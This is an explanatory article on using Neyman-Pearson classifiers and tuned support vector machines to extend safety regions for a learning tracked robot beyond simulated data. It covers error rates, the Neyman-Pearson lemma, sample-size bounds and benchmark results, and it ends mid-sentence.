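# Neyman-Pearson classifiers for extending safety regions beyond simulated data

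## What is a safety region, and which errors in it do harm?

A Neyman-Pearson classifier sorts items into two classes while keeping the rate of one kind of error below a limit the user chooses. Roboticists have used such classifiers to decide which situations a learning robot may enter. The robot starts with a set of situations that a simulator or a human expert has marked as safe. That set is often too small for useful work, so the classifier enlarges it, at the risk of including situations that harm the robot.

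### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a machine to act when nobody can write down the right action for every situation. The agent is the machine or the software that steers it. A state describes the agent and its surroundings at one moment in numbers, and a policy is the rule that picks an action for each state. After each step, the agent receives a reward, a number that scores how well things are going. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the reward over a whole run, which may mean accepting a lower reward now for a higher one later.

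One example is a search-and-rescue robot from the Czech Technical University in Prague. It runs on tracks and has flippers, which are short extra tracks that it can tilt up and down. Without flippers, a tracked robot cannot climb an obstacle taller than its leading wheel (Číhala, Sarga and colleagues, 2026, *Mapless, Stabilizing, and Anti-Stuck Flipper Control for Articulated Tracked Robots*). In *Autonomous Flipper Control with Safety Constraints*, Pecka, Šalanský and colleagues (2016) set the robot the task of crossing a wooden pallet. The state consisted of two numbers, the pitch of the body and the height of the terrain about 20 centimetres ahead. The actions were the positions of the front and rear pairs of flippers, and the reward was the distance the robot covered in 30 seconds. The policy was a linear formula with six adjustable numbers. Learning meant searching for good values for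 these numbers, which took about 2,000 simulated runs.

Making all those runs on the real robot would risk damaging it, because the algorithm finds out that an action is bad by trying it. A robot that tries the wrong flipper angle on a pallet can topple, slam into the ground or smash a sensor. Such failures do no damage in simulation, but on hardware a fall can break the robot, and a reset can't undo that, as Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) point out in *SafeExplorer*. García and Fernández (2012) note in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent exploring at random, with no prior knowledge, has to visit a dangerous state before anyone can label it dangerous.

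Pursuing reward can lead the robot to damage itself, as random exploration can. When Pecka's group removed the safety constraint in two of their simulated experiments, the share of safe runs soon dropped to almost zero because the algorithm had found faster crossings in which the robot hit the ground too hard. One of these two experiments reached a higher reward than any of the constrained ones.

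*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) divides safe reinforcement learning methods into two broad groups. Some change the quantity that the algorithm maximises, for instance by subtracting a penalty for risk. Others keep that quantity and change how the agent explores, which is what safety regions are used for.

### Safety regions and safety functions

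A safety region is the set of states, or of state-action pairs, that the agent may enter. Pairs are sometimes the better unit because safety can depend on the action as well as the state. For example, a robot resting on the edge of a concrete slab may be safe if it stays put but in danger if it drives forward. The safety function is the rule, computed or learned, for deciding whether a state or pair is in the safety region.

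*Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) proposed an early safety function, with the aim of using learning controllers in industrial plants. A step from one state to the next is fatal if its reward falls below a fixed threshold. A state is supercritical if no policy can guarantee that the agent will avoid a fatal step from there. From a critical state, some policy can guarantee this, but at least one available action is fatal or may lead to a supercritical state. All other states are safe.

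These definitions have to account for future rewards because a state with a high reward can still lead unavoidably to failure. Hans and colleagues tested their method on a simplified simulation of a gas turbine in which more fuel brings more power, but also a humming in the combustion chamber that can wreck the machine. The fatal threshold was a reward of −1. At a fuel level of 0.9 and a humming level of 3, their equations give a reward of about 2.9, more than twice the average that the best possible policy achieves. If the controller then cuts the fuel as fast as the simulation permits, the next three rewards are about 1.9, 0.0 and −3.6. The humming grows faster than the controller can reduce the fuel, and the other available actions make it grow faster still. A safety function that checked only the present reward would have let the agent enter this state, even though it could no longer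 avoid failure from there.

Hans and colleagues therefore had their safety function estimate the lowest reward that would follow if the agent took a given action and then handed control to a backup policy. A backup policy is a second, cautious controller meant to return the system to familiar, safe states. An existing plant controller can fill this role if it acts safely. The agent explored outward from a safe starting state, level by level, and tried only actions that passed the safety function.

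In both of their experiments, exploration stayed safe and covered a large part of the possible states. In the second, the backup policy was learned from a short record of 324 steps and was less safe than the hand-made controller used in the first. Because the safety function depends on the backup policy, it ruled out actions earlier than necessary, and the explored area shrank. The group listed how to estimate the safety function's errors as an open question.

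Much recent work uses the same architecture. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists shields that filter out hazardous actions among the established ways to protect hardware during learning. Daneshmand and colleagues define the safety region as all states within a certain distance of a normal upright stance, let that distance grow on a schedule, and hand control to a recovery policy whenever the robot leaves the region. On three simulated walking tasks, this cut falls during training by a factor of 21 to 255 compared with a standard algorithm. The designers draw the region tightly, so the recovery policy intervenes far more often than the robot would otherwise have fallen. On one of the three tasks, 8.7% of its interventions still ended in a fall.

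A person chose the boundary of this kind of region, but a boundary can also be learned from examples. Schreiter and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, trained a classifier to tell safe from unsafe regions and derived an upper bound on the probability of failure. When a classifier sets the boundary, its error rate on each side is what matters.

### The two errors

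If the Prague robot comes to a tilted slab on the rubble of a collapsed building, the classifier has to label the state "safe" or "unsafe" before the robot drives on. Two of the four possible outcomes are errors.

| | Classifier labels the state safe | Classifier labels the state unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **The state is truly unsafe** | False negative: the robot drives on and may topple, hit the ground hard or break a sensor | Correct: the robot stays out |
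| **The state is truly safe** | Correct: the robot crosses the slab | False positive: the robot stops or takes a detour, and loses time or fails to reach its goal |

A false negative can destroy the robot, while a false positive reduces usefulness, as in the turbine experiment with the weaker backup policy. The two errors need to be judged together, because a classifier that labels every state unsafe has no false negatives but keeps the robot from moving.

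The false negative rate is the share of unsafe states that the classifier labels as safe. Suppose engineers know that, of 1,000 states on the rubble, 200 are unsafe and 800 are safe. A classifier that labels 10 of the 200 unsafe states as safe has a false negative rate of 5%. If it also labels 320 of the 800 safe states as unsafe, its false positive rate is 40% and it makes 330 errors in total. A second classifier that makes 60 errors of each kind makes only 120 in total, so it is more accurate, but it labels as safe six times as many states in which the robot may topple. To prevent this, the Neyman-Pearson criterion puts a limit, written alpha, on the false negative rate, and false positives matter only once that limit is met.

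The 5% is a share of the unsafe states, not of the states inside the region. The first classifier admits 490 states to the region, of which 10, or about 2%, are unsafe. On rubble with a larger share of bad ground, the same false negative rate would make that percentage higher.

Here "positive" means unsafe, just as a positive medical test means that disease was found. A false negative is therefore a danger that the classifier missed. Other work uses different codings. Pecka and colleagues write 1 for a safe run and 0 for an unsafe one, whereas García and Fernández, in their work on exploration, use a risk function that equals 1 where the agent is at risk. If a reader takes 1 to mean "positive", a robot that topples after being classified as safe is a false positive in the first coding and a false negative in the second. Many statistics papers avoid both terms and call the dangerous mistake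 the type I error. When a method is said to control "false positives", it is worth checking which class is positive.

### Two meanings of "beyond simulated data"

A classifier can extend a safety region beyond simulated data in two different senses, and the evidence for the extension is much better in one than in the other.

In the milder sense, the simulator did cover the state but labelled it unsafe because the simulator is designed to be cautious. The Prague group's simulator must never pass an unsafe policy as safe, though it may reject safe ones. For example, if the tracks' grip on the ground is uncertain, such a simulator can try several values and keep the worst result. A gravel slope that the robot could climb on most days is then labelled unsafe. In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Real Unstructured Environments*, Pecka, Zimmermann and Svoboda (2015) wanted to use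 a Neyman-Pearson classifier to extend the safety function to states "where the simulator fails to recognize safe states". Each of these states has a simulated run and a label that may be wrong, but only by marking a safe state as unsafe.

In the stronger sense, no simulation covered the state, so it has no label and the classifier can judge it only by its resemblance to other states. Hans and colleagues allow their safety function to rate state-action pairs that the agent has not yet explored, provided the function can extrapolate well enough. García and Fernández instead treat every unknown state as risky. Their agent keeps a memory of states it has met, counts any state beyond a fixed distance from all of them as unknown, and switches to a trusted baseline behaviour in unknown states. Under their assumptions, all the states that cause damage are unknown, but so are some harmless ones,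 which the agent gives up until its memory grows.

A state's numerical distance from the simulated data is not a reliable sign of novelty either. Číhala and colleagues drove a tracked robot over a log hidden in tall grass. The laser scanner registered the top of the grass, and the best of the controllers that rely on a terrain map got stuck on the log. The software can represent a meadow with a log and a meadow without one as the same state. If the simulator contained only the empty meadow, the robot on the log is in a situation outside the simulated data, even though all its measurements fall well within that data. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) observe in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that robots working outside a controlled setting inevitably meet situations that nobody can list exhaustively in advance.

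### Training data, held-out data and independent samples

An algorithm builds a classifier from a set of labelled states called the training set. A flexible classifier can fit the quirks of that set so closely that it makes very few errors there but many elsewhere, so the error rate on the training set is usually too low an estimate of the error rate on new states. Engineers therefore keep some labelled states out of training, called the held-out set, and count the errors on those. Only the unsafe states in the held-out set help estimate the false negative rate, which is a problem because engineers don't want to collect unsafe states with a real robot.

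The count also has to come from independent samples, meaning that the draw of one state has no influence on the draw of another, as when someone pulls numbered balls from a drum and puts each one back. Statistical guarantees normally also assume that all states, including those the robot will meet later in use, come from the same probability distribution, like balls drawn from the same drum.

Robot data easily break the independence assumption. A controller that reads its state 20 times a second, the rate in the experiments of Číhala and colleagues, stores 600 states in a 30-second run, all from one climb over one obstacle. Neighbouring readings are nearly identical. If an engineer shuffles them and puts half in the training set and half in the held-out set, the classifier is tested on near-copies of its training data, and the measured error rate is again too low. Keeping each run entirely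 on one side of the split prevents this overlap, but it also leaves less evidence, because for many purposes the 600 readings then count as closer to a single example.

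## What does the Neyman-Pearson criterion require?

The criterion comes from hypothesis testing, in which a statistician rejects a default assumption only when the data make it implausible enough. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published the central theorem in 1933. For the Prague robot, the default assumption is that the state ahead is unsafe. Rejecting this assumption when it is true is a false negative, and alpha limits how often that may happen.

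### The formal problem

Let A be the set of states that the classifier labels safe. Unsafe and safe states each have their own probability distribution: the density u(x) describes how common a state x is among unsafe states, and s(x) how common it is among safe ones. Write U(A) for the share of unsafe states that fall in A, and S(A) for the share of safe states that do. The false negative rate is then U(A), and the false positive rate is 1 − S(A). The problem is to choose A so as to

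minimise 1 − S(A), subject to U(A) ≤ α.

The user chooses which error to cap. In a medical example, *A Neyman-Pearson Approach to Statistical Learning* (Scott and Nowak, 2004) caps the share of healthy patients sent for treatment and then minimises missed cancers. *Neyman-Pearson Classification, Convexity and Stochastic Constraints* (Rigollet and Tong, 2011) gives priority to missed tumours instead. The mathematics is the same either way, although Scott and Nowak call the capped error the "false alarm".

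### Why the best rule thresholds a ratio

Suppose a robot can tell only three kinds of ground apart, with these shares:

| Ground | Share of all unsafe states | Share of all safe states | Safe share divided by unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravel | 2% | 50% | 25 |
| Tilted slabs | 8% | 40% | 5 |
| Loose rubble | 90% | 10% | 0.11 |

Admitting a type of terrain to the safety region uses up part of alpha. Gravel comes first because it adds the most safe states per percentage point of alpha. It uses 2 percentage points and adds half of all safe states. Slabs have the next-best ratio. With alpha at 10%, the robot can admit both gravel and slabs, which brings the total to 90% of safe states.

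The same reasoning works for continuous states. The likelihood ratio L(x) = s(x)/u(x) measures how much safe probability a rule gains per unit of unsafe probability when it labels state x safe. The Neyman-Pearson rule labels a state safe when L(x) exceeds a constant k, chosen so that exactly a share α of unsafe states is labeled safe. According to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other rule that respects this limit has a lower false positive rate. To see why, let A be the set of states that the Neyman-Pearson rule labels safe and B the set that another rule labels safe, with U(B) ≤ α.

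1. States in both sets count equally for both rules, so only the differences matter: the states in A but not B ("A-only") and those in B but not A ("B-only").
2. The ratio rule uses the whole budget and the rival uses no more than that, so U(A-only) ≥ U(B-only).
3. Every state in A-only has s(x) > k·u(x), which gives S(A-only) ≥ k·U(A-only). Every state in B-only has s(x) ≤ k·u(x), which gives S(B-only) ≤ k·U(B-only).
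4. Together, S(A-only) ≥ k·U(A-only) ≥ k·U(B-only) ≥ S(B-only). The ratio rule admits at least as many safe states as the rival.

Ties in the ratio complicate this. If alpha is 5%, gravel uses 2 points, which leaves 3, but slabs would need 8. In the full lemma, as Rigollet and Tong give it, the robot uses the remaining 3 points by admitting a slab with probability 3/8, which raises the share of safe states it admits from 50% to 65%. Few engineers would want a robot to decide at random whether to admit a slab, and Scott and Nowak leave randomised rules out of their analysis. When the ratio varies continuously from state to state, ties have probability zero and no randomisation is needed.

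### An example with two normal distributions

*Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) uses two normal distributions with variance 1, which can stand for the scores a classifier gives to unsafe and safe states. Unsafe scores have mean 0 and safe scores have mean 2. The safe density divided by the unsafe density is L(x) = exp(2x − 2), where x is the score. This ratio rises with the score, so a threshold on the ratio is equivalent to a threshold on the score.

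If the two classes are equally common, the rule with the fewest errors puts the threshold at 1, halfway between the means. It accepts 15.9% of unsafe states. Lowering this to 5% requires moving the threshold to 1.645, where the classifier rejects about 36% of safe states.

| Rule | Score threshold | Unsafe states labelled safe | Safe states labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest errors, classes equally common | 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
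| Alpha = 5% | 1.645 | 5% | 36.1% |
| Alpha = 1% | 2.326 | 1% | 62.8% |
| Alpha = 0.1% | 3.090 | 0.1% | 86.2% |

When the scores overlap this much, a very strict alpha leaves little of the safety region usable. Lowering both errors requires a score that separates the classes better.

Thresholding a score is optimal only if the likelihood ratio rises with the score. If the unsafe scores had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the ratio would peak at a score of about 2.7 and fall beyond that, because the wider unsafe distribution would have the higher density at both extremes. A single threshold could still meet the alpha limit, but it would accept some high-scoring states that the optimal rule rejects.

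### Ordinary and cost-sensitive classification

Ordinary classification minimises the total share of errors. If π is the share of unsafe states among all states, that total is π times the false negative rate plus (1 − π) times the false positive rate. Cost-sensitive classification multiplies each term by what the error costs. Admitting a state x then has an expected cost proportional to c_N·π·u(x), where c_N is the cost of a false negative, and rejecting it has an expected cost proportional to c_P·(1 − π)·s(x), where c_P is the cost of a false positive. Admitting is cheaper when

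L(x) > (c_N/c_P) · π/(1 − π).

All three approaches threshold the same ratio but fix k differently. Ordinary classification sets the two misclassification costs equal, while cost-sensitive classification takes them from the user. The Neyman-Pearson rule derives k from alpha. Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020) point out in *Imbalanced classification* that finding k this way requires information about the distributions.

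In the two-normals example, alpha = 5% corresponds to k ≈ 3.63. If the classes are equally common, weighting a false negative 3.63 times as heavily as a false positive gives the same classifier. *Tuning Support Vector Machines for Minimax and Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott, 2010) states that some weighting of the two errors reproduces the Neyman-Pearson solution under suitable conditions, such as continuous distributions within each class. The example with three kinds of ground does not have continuous distributions. At k = 5, admitting slabs always, never or three times in eight gives the same expected weighted error, so no weighting singles out the mixture that alpha = 5% requires.

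The right weighting exists, but the user still has to find it. The search relies on estimates of both error rates, and errors in those estimates lead to the wrong weighting. Davenport and colleagues note that this problem is much milder when the user fixes the costs in advance, because biased estimates can then still lead to a good classifier. Bias matters a great deal under the Neyman-Pearson criterion, including when engineers train a support vector machine to meet it.

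Costs are also hard to state. Scott and Nowak doubt that anyone can objectively say how much worse a missed tumour is than a false alarm, and Feng and colleagues add that assigning such a figure is sometimes immoral. One workaround Feng and colleagues describe sets the cost ratio to (1 − π)/π, the inverse of the class proportions. The proportions then cancel and k equals 1. In the two-normals example, the threshold is again 1, and the classifier accepts 15.9% of unsafe states regardless of how badly a fall would damage the robot.

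### Why the frequency of unsafe states drops out

Both rates in the criterion are shares within a class, so π appears nowhere in the problem or its solution.

The other two approaches do depend on π, and the effect can be large. In the two-normals example, when 20% of states are unsafe, the threshold of the rule with the fewest errors falls from 1 to about 0.31, and the rule accepts 38% of unsafe states. At 1% unsafe, the threshold falls to about −1.3 and the rule accepts 90% of unsafe states, because errors on such rare states add little to the total. The Neyman-Pearson threshold stays at 1.645 throughout. To match it by adjusting costs, a user would have to raise the cost ratio from 3.63 to about 15 in the first case and about 360 in the second.

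This matters for robots because engineers rarely collect unsafe states in their natural proportion. Scott and Nowak give the example of machine faults, where someone often has to make a machine fail, at high cost, to get an example, so the share of faults in the training data doesn't show how common they are in operation.

*Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) covers a case where outsiders distort the proportions. Censors in China delete many social media posts about strikes, so a researcher who trains a classifier to find such posts sees too few of them. Xia and colleagues proved that a researcher who doesn't know the deletion rates cannot recover the rule with the fewest errors, even from unlimited censored data, but can recover the best Neyman-Pearson rule. On posts from the platform Sina Weibo, five ordinary methods missed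 between 67% and 100% of the posts about real strikes. Neyman-Pearson versions with a limit of 20% missed between 15% and 20%.

The proof assumes that deletion changes how many posts of each class remain but not what the posts within a class are like. The same assumption must hold for the robot. If the training set has few unsafe states but the right mix of them, the limit alpha still applies. But if it contains only falls from pallets and the robot then encounters slabs, u(x) has changed and the limit no longer applies.

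### When the user knows the costs

An operator who can price both errors and knows how common unsafe states are should use cost-sensitive classification, since it minimises expected cost by construction. Setting a limit alpha on the false negative rate can cost much more. Suppose that each false negative costs €20,000 in repairs, each false positive costs €50 in lost time, and 20% of states are unsafe. With the two normal distributions, the cheapest rule costs about €38 per state on average. The rule with alpha = 5% costs about €214, which is more than the €40 cost of never moving the robot. The 5% limit is over a hundred times the cheapest rule's false negative rate.

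Alpha can also be too strict. If only one state in a thousand is unsafe, the cheapest rule classifies 29% of unsafe states as safe and costs about €9.50 per state. The rule with alpha = 5% costs about €19 per state, nearly all of it for needless detours.

For Scott and Nowak, the choice depends on which number the user can set more realistically. Their example in favour of a limit is a network monitor that flags suspicious events for inspection, where the acceptable number of flags depends on how many staff are available to check them. The cost-sensitive approach may suit a factory robot with repair invoices and years of logs. A search-and-rescue robot heading to a collapsed building has neither a reliable π nor an agreed cost for failing to reach someone, so a limit is easier to defend. Even then, it helps to work out the cost ratio that the chosen alpha implies.

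### Learning the rule from examples

The lemma assumes that u(x) and s(x) are known, but for real terrain they aren't, so the classifier has to be learned from a sample of labelled states.

Choosing the threshold at which 5% of the unsafe states in the sample pass does not reliably keep the true false negative rate at or below 5%. Tong and colleagues tried this on 1,000 simulated data sets of 1,000 points each, drawn from the two normal distributions, and the true rate was above 5% in about half of them. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the error over five parts of the data, did no better. The observed rate varies around the true one, so when the observed rate is set exactly at the limit, the true rate exceeds the limit about half the time. Because an unrepresentative sample can always produce a bad classifier, guarantees in this field hold only with a stated probability, 1 − delta.

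Scott and Nowak credit Cannon, Howse, Hush and Scovel with the first theoretical analysis, in 2002. Cannon and colleagues fixed a family of classifiers in advance and chose the one with the lowest observed false positive rate among those whose observed false negative rate was at most α + ε₀/2, where ε₀ is a small tolerance. The extra ε₀/2 keeps chance errors in the sample from excluding the best classifier in the family. If, for every classifier in the family, the observed false negative rate is within ε₀/2 of the true rate and the observed false positive rate is within ε₁/2, then the chosen classifier has a true false negative rate of at most α + ε₀ and a true false positive rate at most ε₁ above that of the best classifier whose true false negative rate is at most α. Cannon and colleagues proved that both bounds hold with high probability if the sample is large and the family is not too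 flexible.

Scott and Nowak made the bounds much tighter by letting the tolerances shrink as the number of examples in each class grows. In one comparison, half the examples were unsafe, both tolerances were 0.2, and there was an 80% chance that both bounds would hold. For one very simple family of classifiers, the earlier analysis required 2,887,079 examples and theirs required 97,104. For a finite family of 65,536 classifiers, 1,409 were enough. But with a tolerance of 0.2, a user who asked for an error rate of at most 5% might get 25%.

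They also proved that both error rates converge to those of the lemma's ideal rule if the family becomes richer at a suitable pace as data accumulate. Convergence can be slow when each state has many measurements. For one type of decision tree, their bound on the average excess error shrinks like n^(−1/(d+1)), where n is the number of examples and d is the number of measurements per state. Halving this bound takes 8 times as much data with two measurements per state, as in the pallet experiment, and about 2,000 times as much with ten.

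Both analyses guarantee only that the true false negative rate stays below alpha plus a tolerance. Rigollet and Tong wanted it to stay below alpha, so they set a stricter limit than alpha on the sample, where Cannon's group had set a looser one. Their classifiers are weighted averages of M simple ones. To make the optimisation tractable, they replaced the count of errors with a convex penalty that is never smaller than the count. Under one common penalty, the hinge loss, an unsafe state that the classifier labels correctly but with only half the maximum confidence still counts as half an error. The average penalty on n unsafe examples must not exceed alpha − κ/√n, where κ grows slowly with M and with the required confidence level, 1 − delta. They proved that the true false negative rate then stays below alpha with probability at least 1 − delta, and that the false positive rate, measured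 by the same penalty, approaches the best achievable value as the number of examples in both classes grows.

This safety margin requires a lot of data. With two simple classifiers, the hinge loss, and alpha and delta both at 5%, the formula gives κ ≈ 11.8. The tightened limit is then below zero until the sample contains about 56,000 unsafe examples. The result on false positives requires at least sixteen times as many.

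The margin can also exclude safe states no matter how much data is available. Rigollet and Tong constructed a case in which every available classifier admits either exactly a share alpha of the unsafe states or no states at all. Any classifier that stays strictly below alpha therefore rejects every safe state. Where the trade-off is smooth, the loss is small. In the two-normals example, tightening the limit from 5% to 4.9% excludes less than an additional half a percentage point of safe states.

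Scott and Nowak gave explicit algorithms for computing such classifiers with histograms and with their decision trees. For the version with a convex penalty, Barlaud, Combettes and Fillatre (2015), in *Constrained Convex Neyman-Pearson Classification Using an Outer Approximation Splitting Method*, proposed what they describe as the first specific algorithm. It alternates between a step that lowers the penalty for false positives and a correction that brings the classifier back within the limit on false negatives. Tong and colleagues instead set the threshold from the ranked scores of held-out unsafe states. Their method works with almost any scoring classifier and guarantees the limit alpha on false negatives with probability 1 − delta, but it lacks the guarantee that the false positive rate is close to the best possible.

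## How is a support vector machine trained to meet the criterion?

A support vector machine is a classifier that places the boundary between two classes as far as it can from the nearest training examples. It gives each state a score, and an engineer can move the threshold on that score after training. The engineer can also make errors on unsafe states count for more during training. Either adjustment can be used to aim for a false negative rate below a chosen alpha, but neither guarantees that the true rate stays below it.

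### Margin, slack and hinge loss

In the simplest machine, the score of a state x is a weighted sum of its measurements plus a constant:

f(x) = w·x + b.

Here w holds one weight per measurement and b is the offset. The machine labels a state safe if its score f(x) is above zero. In training, each safe state has y = +1 and each unsafe state has y = −1, so a higher score means a safer state. "Unsafe" is still the positive class, even though y = −1 for unsafe states.

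If one flat boundary separates the two classes, usually many do. Training selects the one with the widest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training state. When w is scaled so that the nearest states score +1 and −1, the gap between the classes is 2/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The gap is widest when w is shortest, so training minimises ½‖w‖² while requiring y·f(x) ≥ 1 for every training state.

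Real classes overlap, so no w meets that requirement. Training therefore allows each state i a slack ξ_i = max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), the amount by which y·f(x) falls short of 1. This is the hinge loss. For example, an unsafe state with a score of −2 has no slack. With a score of −0.4, it is still labeled correctly but lies inside the margin, so its slack is 0.6. With a score of +0.5, the machine wrongly labels it safe, and its slack is 1.5. Every state with positive slack is a margin error, even if its label is correct.

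### Kernels

A flat boundary often separates the classes poorly. For example, a robot may be in danger when it pitches steeply forward or back but safe in between, so no single threshold on the pitch separates the classes. If the engineer adds the square of the pitch as a second measurement, a flat boundary can separate them.

A kernel adds such measurements without computing them. Training uses the states only through inner products between pairs of them, and the kernel k(x, x′) supplies the inner product that the enlarged lists of measurements would have. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical states and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ controls how fast it falls. The score becomes

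f(x) = Σ a_i·y_i·k(x_i, x) + b,

where training sets the numbers a_i ≥ 0. Most of them are usually zero, and the training states with a_i above zero are the support vectors. A new state scores high if it resembles safe support vectors more than unsafe ones. Far from all of them, every kernel term is close to zero and the sign of b alone decides the label.

### Separate weights for the two classes

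The ordinary machine, or C-SVM, minimises ½‖w‖² plus C times the total slack. A large C makes slack expensive and the boundary follows the training data closely. The 2C-SVM splits the penalty by class:

minimise ½‖w‖² + Cγ·(slack of safe states) + C(1 − γ)·(slack of unsafe states).

The parameter γ lies between 0 and 1. Lowering it increases the relative penalty for slack on unsafe states, which pushes the boundary away from them. This is cost-sensitive classification that uses hinge loss instead of counting errors.

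The effect is easy to see when one class is much larger. Lee's *The Solution Path for the Balanced 2C-SVM* compares the ordinary machine with one whose class weights are inversely proportional to the class sizes. On a set of breast cancer records with about 71% of the examples in one class, the ordinary machine misclassified 71% of the smaller class and 8% of the larger. With balanced weights, these error rates were 46% and 21%. Balancing narrows the difference between the two error rates but does not set a target for either.

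### Shifting the offset or changing the weights

*Controlling False Alarms with Support Vector Machines* (Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott, 2006) compares two ways of reaching a target. Its "false alarm" is a member of class −1 that the machine puts in class +1, which is a false negative in this report.

The method that takes less computation starts with an ordinary support vector machine tuned to make few errors overall. The engineer then shifts the offset b until at most a fraction alpha of the unsafe training states score above zero. The alternative is to train many machines with different class weights and estimate both error rates for each. Among the machines whose estimated false negative rate is at most alpha, the engineer keeps the one with the lowest estimated false positive rate.

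Shifting the offset can't change the boundary's direction. Suppose a robot has two independent, normally distributed measurements. Both average 0 among unsafe states and 2 among safe ones. Among unsafe states, the first has a standard deviation of 1 and the second a standard deviation of 2; among safe states, these are reversed. An ordinary support vector machine with a flat boundary, trained on equal numbers from each class, gives both measurements the same weight because the problem is symmetric. When its offset is shifted to reach alpha = 1%, it accepts about 30% of safe states. A boundary that weights the first measurement four times as heavily as the second accepts 48% at the same limit, because unsafe states vary less in the first measurement. A heavier penalty for misclassifying unsafe states during training tilts the boundary to give the first measurement more weight.

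### The 2ν form

The class weights are awkward to search over because C has no upper end. Davenport and colleagues therefore used an equivalent machine, the 2ν-SVM, which Chew, Bogner and Lim had proposed in 2001. It replaces C with a number ν and lets training choose the width of the margin, ρ ≥ 0, in units of the score. With n training states in all, it solves

minimise ½‖w‖² − νρ + (γ/n)·(slack of safe states) + ((1 − γ)/n)·(slack of unsafe states),

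where slack now measures how far y·f(x) falls short of ρ. If n_s of the training states are safe and n_u are unsafe, two new parameters can stand in for ν and γ:

ν_s = νn/(2γn_s) and ν_u = νn/(2(1 − γ)n_u).

In every non-trivial solution, the parameter ν_u is an upper bound on the share of unsafe training states that are margin errors and a lower bound on the share that are support vectors. The parameter ν_s gives the same bounds for safe training states. Davenport and colleagues write these parameters as ν+ and ν−.

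For example, with 200 unsafe and 800 safe training states, setting ν_u = 0.05 and ν_s = 0.4 allows at most 10 unsafe and 320 safe states to be margin errors. The formulas give γ ≈ 0.03, so training penalizes a unit of slack on an unsafe state 32 times as heavily as on a safe one.

Lee notes that every wrongly labelled training state is also a margin error, so ν_u also caps the false negative rate on the training set. Setting ν_u to alpha does not ensure that the rate stays within alpha on new states. A Gaussian kernel can separate any training set in which no two identical states have different labels, so a low training error rate is weak evidence of a low rate elsewhere. On the training set, the cap is also stricter than a limit on false negatives alone, because it counts states that the machine labels correctly but that lie inside the margin. Davenport and colleagues therefore search over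 values of ν_u.

Davenport and colleagues proved in 2010 that for any solution of the 2C form there is a ν that yields the same classifier, and that the converse holds for every non-trivial solution of the 2ν form. Raising ν corresponds to lowering C. The 2ν problem has a solution exactly when neither ν_u nor ν_s exceeds 1, so an evenly spaced grid on a square covers every case. With the 2C form, the engineer has to guess where to stop increasing C. Davenport notes in his 2007 master's thesis, *Error Control for Support Vector Machines*, that once C is large enough to separate the training data, larger values return the same classifier.

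### The tuning procedure

The full search in the 2010 paper has five steps.

1. Lay out a grid of 50 values of ν_u, 50 of ν_s and 50 kernel widths from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁴, which makes 125,000 settings.
2. For each setting, estimate both error rates by five-fold cross-validation: divide the training set into five parts, train on four, count errors on the fifth, and rotate.
3. Smooth each set of estimates by replacing every value with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours on the grid.
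4. Among the settings with a smoothed false negative rate of at most alpha, pick the one with the lowest smoothed false positive rate.
5. Train a final machine with that setting on the whole training set.

Smoothing is used because the search compares many settings and favours those whose error estimates are low by chance. Suppose a setting has an actual false negative rate of 8% and the training set has 100 unsafe states. If the errors are independent, the estimated rate will be 5% or lower about 18% of the time. Among ten such settings with independent estimates, the chance that at least one appears to meet a 5% limit is 86%.

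Davenport and colleagues noticed that the error rates change gradually from one grid point to the next, so an isolated low value is probably noise. Their two-dimensional smoothing window covers three by three grid points and gives the central point about 20% of the weight. If a setting has an estimate of 4% and all eight neighbours have 8%, smoothing raises the 4% to about 7.2%, and the setting no longer meets a 5% limit. The three-dimensional window also averages over neighbouring kernel widths. Smoothing can't remove an error that all neighbours share, which happens when the unsafe states in the training set are unrepresentative.

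With five-fold cross-validation, the full grid takes 625,000 training runs, and a coordinate search takes far fewer. The search starts at the centre of the square, where both parameters are 0.5, and tests the settings along the horizontal and vertical lines through that point. It then moves to the best setting and repeats, stopping when the best setting no longer changes. If no setting on the first lines meets the limit, the search continues from the one with the lowest estimated false negative rate. In the 2010 experiments, the full grid took roughly 50 times as long as tuning an ordinary support vector machine, while a coordinate search that included the kernel width took about the same time as the ordinary machine.

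### Results on benchmark data

Davenport and colleagues tested both approaches on public benchmark data, none of it from robots. Below, "unsafe" means the class whose error rate must stay within the limit.

The 2006 experiments used four data sets with 140 to 400 training examples and 2 to 13 measurements each. Three were real, and the fourth, "banana", was synthetic. Each was split into training and test data in 100 ways. Alpha was 10%, and the estimates came from leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out one example at a time. The table gives average false negative and false positive rates on the test data.

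| Data set | Ordinary machine, shifted offset | Full grid, no smoothing | Full grid, smoothed | Coordinate search, no smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid | 5.7% / 45.5% | 9.8% / 6.4% | 8.7% / 3.2% | 8.4% / 3.9% |
| Heart | 8.6% / 55.3% | 12.4% / 21.9% | 11.3% / 23.1% | 10.6% / 23.0% |
| Breast cancer | 0% / 100% | 15.6% / 66.8% | 11.2% / 68.9% | 11.4% / 68.3% |
| Banana | 10.9% / 33.4% | 11.4% / 12.0% | 10.4% / 12.4% | 10.4% / 12.5% |

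The shifted machine usually stayed within the limit on average, but it produced many false positives. On the breast cancer data it labelled everything unsafe. Searching over class weights gave far fewer false positives, but even the smoothed grid had an average false negative rate above 10% on three of the four data sets. On the thyroid data, its average was within the limit at 8.7%, but the standard deviation was 6 percentage points, so it must have exceeded the limit on many individual splits, although some of that spread comes from the small test sets.

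To rank the methods, Davenport and colleagues used a score that adds the false positive rate to the relative excess over alpha:

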